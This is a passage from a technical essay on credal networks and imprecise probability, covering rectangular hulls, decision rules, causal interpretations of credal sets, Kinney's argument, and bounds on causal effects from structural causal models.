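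If missing arrows mean complete independence and the tables are ambiguous, the set generally can't be rectangular. Suppose someone learns the variables of the chain W → X → Y → Z one after another. In each distribution in the complete extension, the probability of y given x must be the same whether w is true or false. A rectangular set can combine one value after w with a different value after not-w, which breaks the independence. The irrelevant natural extension allows such combinations and is rectangular for the chain.

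The main drawback of rectangularity is that the enlarged set may contradict what the person knows. In the coin example, the probability of heads on the fair coin ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 even before the announcement. The hull also fails the DAG condition for the original graph. It contains a distribution in which Y lands heads with probability 0.9 after a match and 0.5 after a mismatch. Each coin then has probability 0.7 of heads, but the probability of two heads is 0.45, not the 0.49 that independence requires.

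Decision rules also eliminate fewer options when the probabilities can be chosen separately. Kikuti and colleagues give a problem with twelve strategies in which the same unknown probability, between 0.25 and 0.75, applies at eight places. Only three strategies are E-admissible, but eleven are if the probability can take a different value at each place.

A set can also be rectangular for someone who learns a parameter before the data but not for someone who learns them in the usual order, data first. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, reports that if every observation is possible under every parameter value, no set can be rectangular for both orders unless the prior over the parameter is exact. Similarly, when Antonucci reversed an arrow, the local choices could no longer be made independently.

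### When the enlarged set is acceptable

Lim argues that people who apply the worst-case rule after updating are in effect using a rectangular hull, because their choices match the best plan for someone whose set is the hull. He takes the original set as the correct statement of a person's ambiguity, so he asks when the hull preserves her beliefs about the parameter that matters for her payoff.

In a simplified version of his example, a policy had an effect of either −2 or 2 in a study population, each with probability 1/2. Its effect in the target population lies within 1 of its effect in the study. The decision maker also believes that the two effects are equal on average, so the expected effect in the target population, and with it the expected payoff from approving the policy, is 0 under every member of her set. If the data reveal that the study effect was −2, the worst expected effect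 in the target population is −3. If they reveal that it was 2, the worst is 1. Before seeing the data, someone who chooses in this way in effect values approval at the average of these two, −1, and ranks it below rejection, which has payoff 0. No member of her set gives −1, because that value combines the −3 from a member in which the possible target effects are −3 and 3 with the 1 from a member in which they are −1 and 1.

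If she drops the belief that the effects are equal on average, the combination of −3 and 1 belongs to her original set, and updating introduces no new beliefs about the target effect. Lim proves a general theorem for sets in which every member gives the data the same probabilities. He groups together the parameter values that the data cannot distinguish. The hull preserves the original beliefs about the parameter exactly when the probability of each group is exact and the distributions within different groups can be chosen freely. Lim calls this condition partially identified ambiguity, and he recommends using the worst-case rule after updating only when it holds. A person whose beliefs meet the condition never does worse, by her own valuation, with a more informative experiment, so she has no reason to avoid free information.

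The condition corresponds to a fork whose parent is the study effect and whose children are the target effect and the data. The tables for the study effect and the data are exact, and the target effect has a separate local set for each study effect. The hull still does not satisfy the DAG condition, because the distribution of the target effect may depend on the data even when the study effect is known. Lim accepts this as genuine caution, since no data could test it. He objects only when the hull changes the person's prior beliefs about the parameter. The mystery-coin set fails his condition, because the distributions after a match and after a mismatch are linked. He would advise that person to follow her original plan and take the ticket.

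The update rule of infra-Bayesianism avoids the conflict without enlarging the set. It does this by storing, with each updated distribution, the probability of the evidence and the expected payoff had the evidence been different, both calculated from the distribution before the update.

### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a DAG with decision nodes and utility nodes added to the usual nodes for uncertain variables. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker knows the parent's value when choosing, and the parents of a utility node determine the payoff. In the diagram for the coin problem, an arrow runs from Z to a decision node, and arrows run from Y and the decision node to a utility node. If the tables of the uncertain variables are credal sets, each policy has a range of expected payoffs.

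The number of policies grows quickly. The coin problem has four. Kikuti and colleagues give an example of a two-option decision that follows one variable and one earlier decision, each with four values. The person might have to decide in any of 16 situations, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies for that decision alone.

de Campos and Ji turn the search for the best policy into a calculation of upper bounds in a credal network. They replace each decision with a variable whose local set contains every distribution, so that choosing a policy means choosing from the local sets. They also rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each as the probability of a yes-or-no variable. The policy with the highest expected payoff is then the one that gives these variables the highest total probability.

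The same method accepts ambiguous tables for the uncertain variables, but it maximises over these too, which amounts to assuming the best case. In the coin problem it would choose the ticket after only one of the two announcements, because that policy could be worth $65. A worst-case chooser must instead find each policy's lowest expected payoff before comparing the policies.

If the choices at different nodes are free, a consequentialist who follows the worst-case rule can work backwards through the decisions, keeping only the lower and upper expected payoffs from each later decision. Kikuti and colleagues show that this shortcut fails for E-admissibility, because the two bounds do not record which distributions produce them. Their approach also needs the decisions to have a fixed order. Some influence diagrams leave the order open, so a consequentialist can't tell which decisions still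 lie ahead.

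## Reading the arrows as causes

Under the DAG condition, the graphs A → B and B → A represent the same credal sets, so the arrow's direction carries no causal information. A causal graph also predicts what happens when someone sets a variable from outside instead of observing it.

### Setting a variable in every member

Judea Pearl's notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention that forces X to take the value x. In a causal network, the intervention deletes the factor for X from the product formula and leaves the other factors alone:

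P(all other variables | do(X = x)) = the product of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) over every variable except X,

with X fixed at x wherever it is a parent. On the graph, this amounts to removing the arrows that point into X.

For a credal set, the formula applies to every member. Suppose the doctor with the flu graph gives a patient a drug that always causes a fever. The formula leaves P(flu) · P(cough | flu) in each of her distributions, so she learns nothing about flu or cough from the fever. If she had only observed a fever, she would have learned a good deal about both.

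| What the doctor knows | Probability of flu | Probability of cough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.40 |
| The patient has a fever | 0.17 to 0.82 | 0.17 to 0.71 |
| Her drug has given the patient a fever | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.40 |

If the arrow ran from fever to flu, the graph would represent the same beliefs about those two variables, but causing a fever would change the probability of flu to between 0.17 and 0.82. The set of distributions after an intervention satisfies the DAG condition for the graph without the arrows that the intervention deletes. The intervention preserves any links between the choices at the remaining nodes.

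### When the numbers are someone's credences

*Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences* asks whether a causal network can describe what one person believes. The graph would show what she thinks causes what, and the numbers would be her credences supposing that someone intervenes. But a person with exact credences who does not know the right numbers has to average over the candidates, and averages can violate the Markov condition. In the mint example, averaging made the two coins dependent in the person's beliefs, although she is sure that neither affects the other. An arrow between the coins would imply that turning one over changes the probability for the other.

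Averaging also causes trouble when the person does accept an arrow. Suppose she has two hypotheses about a drug. Either it works and doctors prescribe it widely, or it doesn't work and they prescribe it rarely.

| Hypothesis | Share of patients who take the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The drug has no effect | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

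Under each hypothesis, the graph drug → recovery is correct, so recovery is as probable for someone seen taking the drug as for someone forced to take it. Suppose she gives each hypothesis a weight of 0.5. Seeing a patient take the drug is evidence that it works, which raises the weight of that hypothesis to 0.9 and makes the probability of recovery 0.84. Forcing a patient to take it gives no evidence about the hypotheses, so the probability of recovery is 0.6. The graph drug → recovery requires these two probabilities to be equal. Any other graph over the two variables implies that forcing a patient to take the drug leaves the probability of recovery at its overall value, 0.57. So no causal network over these variables matches her averaged beliefs.

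If she instead holds the set of both hypotheses, every member fits the graph. She could also keep exact credences and add the hypothesis as a third variable with arrows to the other two, as with the mint's specification, but she would then need a prior for it. Zhang and colleagues have not decided what to do when a person has such a prior. They think it is unreasonable to ignore the prior, but also that the averaged distribution can't fully represent her beliefs unless one gives up the Markov condition. They suggest that the set and the prior over it may together represent her credences.

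### A set of causal networks with one graph

In a causal credal network, each member of the set is a collection of distributions, one for each possible intervention and one for no intervention. Every collection must form a causal network with the same graph. This requirement adds the intervention formula to the DAG condition.

The collections determine which arrows the graph needs. If setting X to different values changes the probability of Y while interventions hold every other variable fixed, the graph must contain X → Y. Without that arrow, all of Y's parents are among the variables held fixed, so the formula gives Y the same probability whatever the value of X. Conversely, if X never makes a difference in this test, we can delete the arrow from X to Y and still have a causal network. Deleting all such arrows leaves the simplest graph.

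The result requires every combination of values to have positive probability when nobody intervenes. Suppose a switch turns on a light only when the power is on, and the power is always off. The formula then places no constraint on what happens when the power is on, because the probability of the light being on given that the power is on is undefined. A graph with an arrow from power to light and none from the switch satisfies the formula, although the switch would affect the light if someone restored the power.

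For a set, an arrow from X to Y is necessary if X makes a difference to Y under at least one member, and the simplest graph contains every necessary arrow. Unlike the smallest graph for a set of distributions, this graph does not depend on a chosen order of the variables. The flu graph and the collider fever → flu ← cough were equally good representations of {Q₁, Q₂}, the two distributions in each of which flu was linked to only one symptom. If flu causes the fever under Q₁ and the cough under Q₂, only the flu graph is correct, since giving someone a fever would not give them flu.

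A complete graph represents any credal set, but some sets of causal hypotheses have no common causal graph. In the example about stress, sleep and headaches, suppose the arrows of the collider and the chain are causal. Headaches then disturb sleep under P₁, and poor sleep causes headaches under P₂. A common graph would need both arrows, which would form a cycle. A person can therefore use a causal credal network if she is unsure how strong an effect is or whether it exists, but not if she is unsure which way it runs.

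### Choices that change the probabilities

To base these credences on choice, Zhang and colleagues have to drop the standard assumption that a person's options do not affect the probability of the states on which the payoffs depend. An example from James Joyce, discussed by Blackwell (2023) in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, shows why. A man offers to "protect" a parked car for $10, and replacing a broken windshield costs $400. Whether or not the windshield breaks, the driver is $10 better off if she hasn't paid. But if it breaks with probability 0.1 when she pays and 0.9 when she doesn't, paying costs her $50 on average and refusing costs $360.

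Zhang and colleagues give each option an index, which can stand for an intervention, and evaluate the option with the distribution for that index. Each member of the set is then a list of distributions, one for each index. An option is acceptable if it is E-admissible, which here means best under at least one list.

A person's choices determine her set of lists uniquely. The proof extends the menu that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane used to tell any two sets of distributions apart. For example, in one list a patient recovers with probability 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it. The menu for this list contains a sure $5 and four bets.

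| Option | Payoff if the patient recovers | Payoff otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | $5 | $5 |
| Give the drug and bet on recovery | $5.56 | $0 |
| Give the drug and bet against recovery | $0 | $50 |
| Withhold the drug and bet on recovery | $16.67 | $0 |
| Withhold the drug and bet against recovery | $0 | $7.14 |

Under this list, every option is worth $5. Under any other list, at least one bet is worth more than $5, so the sure payment is acceptable exactly when this list is in the person's set.

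Such choices show which effects go together as well as how large each might be. Suppose a person's set consists of (0.9, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.3), where each pair gives the probability of recovery with and without the drug. She is certain that the drug raises the probability of recovery by ten points. Adding (0.9, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8) would leave both ranges unchanged, but she would no longer be certain that the drug helps. Her choices from the menus for the added pairs distinguish the two sets.

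The theorem covers uniqueness only. Zhang and colleagues suspect that at least one more axiom is needed to guarantee that every choice pattern obeying their rules comes from some set of lists. The rules also do not require the lists to fit a graph, which is a further judgement the person makes.

### Kinney's argument

Kinney doubts that credal networks can generally represent causes. This matters for networks like one he cites, which models debris flows in the Swiss canton of Ticino from inputs that include land use and soil moisture. For one set of inputs, it gives a severe flow a probability between 0.46 and 0.69. To predict whether a change in land use would make severe flows rarer, its users need the arrows to be causal.

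He starts with exact probabilities, where he holds that a graph can be read causally if and only if it satisfies the Markov condition and minimality. He proves that the Markov condition is equivalent to two principles about causes. The first is that an event's direct causes screen it off from the causes of those causes. If stress affects lung cancer only through smoking, someone who knows whether a person smokes learns nothing more about their cancer risk from hearing about their stress. The second, from Hans Reichenbach, is that two correlated variables must be connected as cause and effect or through a common cause, as smoking connects yellow fingers and lung cancer. Minimality rules out arrows that could be removed without violating the Markov condition.

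Kinney then proposes that a credal network has a causal interpretation if and only if every distribution in the set satisfies both conditions with the graph. He also considers two variables X and Y that are epistemically independent but not completely independent. (He calls complete independence "strong", since he does not require convex sets.) The draws from the three urns can be related in this way.

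If the modeller reads the Markov condition as complete independence, she has to draw an arrow between X and Y. Kinney holds that some member of the set makes X and Y independent, so the arrow is unnecessary for that member, which violates minimality. He calls this a possible false positive. If she reads the Markov condition as epistemic independence, she leaves the arrow out, and any member under which X and Y are dependent violates the Markov condition. This is a possible false negative. Using complete independence for the Markov condition and epistemic independence for minimality does not help, because the modeller must then both include the arrow and omit it.

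### Does some member make the two independent?

The argument against omitting the arrow holds, because complete independence fails if even one distribution in the set makes the variables dependent. To rule out including the arrow, the set must also contain a distribution under which the variables are independent, and Kinney asserts that it does without proving it.

He is right for a closed set and two variables with no parents. Let u be the highest probability that any member assigns to x, and let P be a member that assigns it. By epistemic independence, conditioning on the value of Y does not raise any member's probability for x above u. The probability of x under P is an average of its probabilities given y and given not-y. That average is u and neither probability exceeds u, so both equal u, and X and Y are independent under P. In Kinney's version of the urns, this happens when urns B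 and C both hold 70 red balls. If X has more than two values, the argument works for any member whose distribution for X is an extreme point of the hull, because an extreme point is not an average of other distributions.

The step can fail for a set that isn't closed, although few people's beliefs look like the following example. The set contains all the distributions under which the probability of each variable, given either value of the other, lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.5, except those that make X and Y independent. Leaving those out doesn't change the ranges, so X and Y are still epistemically independent, but they are dependent under every distribution in the set.

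A more serious gap appears when X and Y have a common parent Z, because the member that makes them independent given z may differ from the one that makes them independent given not-z. In Walley's example, two variables each have a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Four extreme points of the set make X and Y independent, and another, with probabilities 2/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/3, makes them dependent. Suppose each member of a new set uses this dependent distribution for one value of Z and one of the four independent ones for the other value, which gives eight members, and let Z have probability 1/2 throughout. Given either value of Z, learning X leaves the range for Y at 0.4 to 0.5, and the same holds with X and Y exchanged, so X and Y are epistemically independent given Z. Yet every member makes them dependent for one value of Z, so the arrow X → Y is necessary for all eight, as are the arrows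 from Z. The complete graph Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y therefore meets Kinney's condition for a causal reading, although his argument implies that it can't.

This counterexample works only if the choice of distribution for one value of Z restricts the choice for the other. If the person's set also includes a distribution in which X and Y are independent given each value of Z, the arrow X → Y is unnecessary for that distribution, and Kinney's conclusion holds.

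With more variables, the arrow from X to Y can also be necessary even when X and Y are independent. For example, X might raise Y directly and lower it by the same amount through a third variable. Kinney mentions such systems as a reason to require minimality instead of faithfulness.

### Minimality for each member or for the set

Member-level minimality fails in many cases where the variables are not epistemically independent. One is the earlier example of the doctor whose range for fever among flu patients, 10% to 90%, overlapped her range for other patients. Flu and fever are not epistemically independent for her, since learning that a patient has flu changes her range for fever. But on Kinney's condition, her graph has no causal interpretation, only because she is unsure whether flu causes fever.

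This also undermines a remedy that Kinney considers. He suggests that a causal reading would be safe if no pair of variables were epistemically but not completely independent, and if the set met the Markov condition and minimality under complete independence. The doctor's set meets all these requirements, but its arrow is still a possible false positive.

The alternative is to apply the Markov condition to every member and minimality only to the set, as Zhang and colleagues in effect do. A missing arrow then means that the person rules out a direct effect, and an arrow means that she allows for one. The doctor allows for an effect of flu on fever, so her arrow from flu to fever is correct. Requiring the Markov condition of every member is still reasonable, because if even one member violates it, the person allows for a dependence that the graph rules out.

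The drawback is that an arrow no longer commits her to an effect, so a reader can't tell from the graph whether she is certain that flu causes fever or merely can't exclude it. The reader can tell from the local sets, because she is certain if every probability of fever with flu exceeds every probability without it. For anyone unsure whether an effect exists, this drawback seems smaller than having no causal graph.

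### Kinney's replies to objections

Kinney expects critics to say that his condition is too strong. He first considers the weakest alternative, which requires only that some member of the set satisfy both conditions. Suppose a person's set contains every distribution that gives each combination of values a probability strictly between zero and one. Under the weak condition, she could read any graph causally, although her beliefs express almost complete ignorance. This is a good objection to the weak condition but not to minimality at the level of the set, because her set violates the Markov condition for every graph with a missing arrow. It fits only complete graphs. In these graphs, an arrow means that any effect in the chosen direction is possible. The direction remains an extra commitment, as it is for an exact distribution.

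He also rejects intermediate conditions, such as one that accepts false negatives in order to avoid false positives. Kinney replies that preferring one kind of error to the other takes ethical or pragmatic reasons, while the question of whether a graph has a causal interpretation is purely about knowledge. But the set-level rule doesn't quite choose between errors, because the doctor who draws an arrow for a possible effect is not making a mistake if everyone understands that the arrow means "possible".

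He grants that his remedy would disqualify many reasonable sets of beliefs, and he compares a credal network to an impressionist painting, which may convey how a landscape looks but is a poor guide to the heights of its hills. He thinks that with exact probabilities, all the suitable graphs for a distribution join the same pairs of variables and differ only in the directions of the arrows, but the Markov condition and minimality do not guarantee this. The flu graph, which has no arrow between fever and cough, satisfies both conditions for the original flu distribution, and so does the graph with arrows from fever to cough and from both to flu. Graphs that imply the same independencies do join the same pairs, but these two graphs imply different ones. Some of the same ambiguity therefore remains even with exact probabilities.

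Another critic might object that causal facts rest on objective chances, which are exact, so an imprecise model only shows that its author lacks the evidence for a causal claim. Kinney answers that most models in the special sciences mix chance with the modeller's ignorance, and that denying all of them a causal reading would go too far. He also does not assume that chances must be exact.

### Known mechanisms and an unknown background

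Credal sets also arise in causal models even when the data are exact. In a structural causal model, an equation determines each observed variable from its observed parents and from unobserved background variables. Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020), in *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks*, assume that the equations are known but the distributions of the background variables are not. The data then constrain those distributions through linear equations, which define a credal set for each background variable. Since the structural equations are tables of zeros and ones, the model is a credal network. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, and ordinary credal-network algorithms compute bounds on its effects.

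Suppose the two observed variables in their simplest example are treatment and recovery. The background variable for recovery has five values. Patients with two of the values never recover, those with two others always recover, and those with the fifth recover only if treated. If 60% of treated and 40% of untreated patients recover, then 40% always recover, 20% recover only with treatment and 40% never recover. The data do not show how the patients who never recover are split between their two background values, so they do not determine the background distribution. They still determine the effect of treatment exactly, because it does not depend on this split.

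The known equations matter here because they exclude patients whom the treatment harms. Without that exclusion, the share of patients who recover only without treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 40% given the same data, and the share who recover only with treatment could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Zaffalon and colleagues note that one can always handle unknown equations this way, by letting the background variable list every possible response.

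A 1994 paper by Balke and Pearl gives an example of a clinical trial in which the drug's effect is ambiguous. The trial encourages some patients to take the drug, then records who takes it and who is still ill.

| Group | Took it, ill | Took it, well | Didn't take it, ill | Didn't take it, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Not encouraged | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

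Comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't is misleading, because a background factor may influence both their choice and their health. People fall into sixteen background types, each combining one of four responses to encouragement (always take the drug, never take it, take it only if encouraged, take it only if not encouraged) with one of four responses to the drug.

If everyone took the drug, the ill would include the 0.32 from the first row and the 0.14 from the second. This counts any ill always-takers twice and leaves out the never-takers. So

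P(ill | do(drug)) = 0.32 + 0.14 + (never-takers who would be ill with it) − (always-takers who are ill with it).

Never-takers appear among the people without the drug in both rows. From the first row, at most 0.04 of all patients are ill never-takers, and from the second, at most 0.02 are healthy never-takers, so never-takers make up at most 0.06 of all patients. The data also imply that the share of never-takers exceeds the share of always-takers by exactly 0.05, so always-takers make up at most 0.01. The probability of illness if everyone took the drug therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.52. Similar reasoning gives 0.67 to 0.68 if nobody took it. The drug therefore lowers the probability of illness by 15 to 23 percentage points.

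Balke and Pearl obtained the same interval by linear programming. Zaffalon and colleagues report a narrower one, with 0.45 to 0.46 for illness with the drug and a reduction of 21 to 23 points, and they say this is because linear programming drops some constraints. But their interval is too narrow, because a mixture of patients with a value of 0.52 reproduces all eight numbers in the table. In this mixture, 6% of patients never take the drug, 1% always take it, 63% take it only if encouraged and 30% take it only if not encouraged. With the drug, all of the 6% would be ill, none of the 1%, 32 of the 63 points and 14 of the 30, which adds up to 52%. Without it, 4 of the 6 points would be ill, none of the 1%, all of the 63% and none of the 30%. The error affects this calculation but not their theorem that the data and the credal network allow the same background distributions.

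In this example, the person has exact beliefs about what she would observe but a range of beliefs about interventions. A credal set over only the observed variables could not represent that range, which is a reason to have each member of the set cover interventions too.

The theorem applies when each observed variable has a single background parent, though one background variable may influence several observed ones. Merging background variables converts other models without directed cycles to this form, but the computation required can grow exponentially. In simulations on small networks, the average width of the bounds was below 0.1. Within one minute, an approximate algorithm handled tree-shaped models with up to 141 observed variables, but only up to 38 when the graph contained loops.

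The method also covers counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who recovered with treatment would have recovered without it. It duplicates the observed variables, so that one copy describes what happened and the other what would have happened, with both sharing the same background variables. In an example about guests at a party, Balke and Pearl calculated a counterfactual probability of 0.79 from a fully specified model. Zaffalon and colleagues got the same exact value from the observed distribution, without the model's equations. When they changed that distribution's probabilities of zero to 0.01 and its probabilities of one to 0.99, the answer widened to a range of 0.75 to 0.85.

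### Later work on bounds and suppositions

Researchers have since compared and extended these algorithms. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) tests several bounding methods, including that of Zaffalon and colleagues, on randomly generated causal models and combines them in one software package. *Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer* (2025) works on models in which background variables may be shared.

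Blackwell represents decisions like the one about the windshield by sets of desirable gambles. A person prefers one act to another if it has the higher expected payoff under every member of her set, after she supposes each act in turn. Blackwell shows that building this preference from what she finds desirable on the supposition of each act separately loses information. Apart from some comparisons with a payoff of zero, the separate judgements yield a preference only if a gap separates the two acts' ranges of expected payoff. For the person who is certain that the drug raises the probability of recovery by ten points, that probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 with the drug and from 0.3 to 0.8 without it. These ranges overlap, so the separate judgements do not favour the drug, although it is better under every member of her set.

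Blackwell also allows a set of rules for supposing, alongside the set of distributions. An act must then be better under every combination of rule and distribution. Someone who doesn't know whether headaches disturb sleep or poor sleep causes headaches could then use a set of causal graphs instead of one, since each graph gives its own rule for interventions.

Gebharter (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, takes the opposite approach and derives several kinds of supposition from a single causal model. He treats supposing that something is in fact true as ordinary conditioning and supposing that it were true as an intervention. He also proposes a new rule for partial subjunctive suppositions. The account uses exact credences, so someone who is unsure of the model's numbers and averages over their possible values still faces the problem of the drug that doctors prescribe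 more often when it works.
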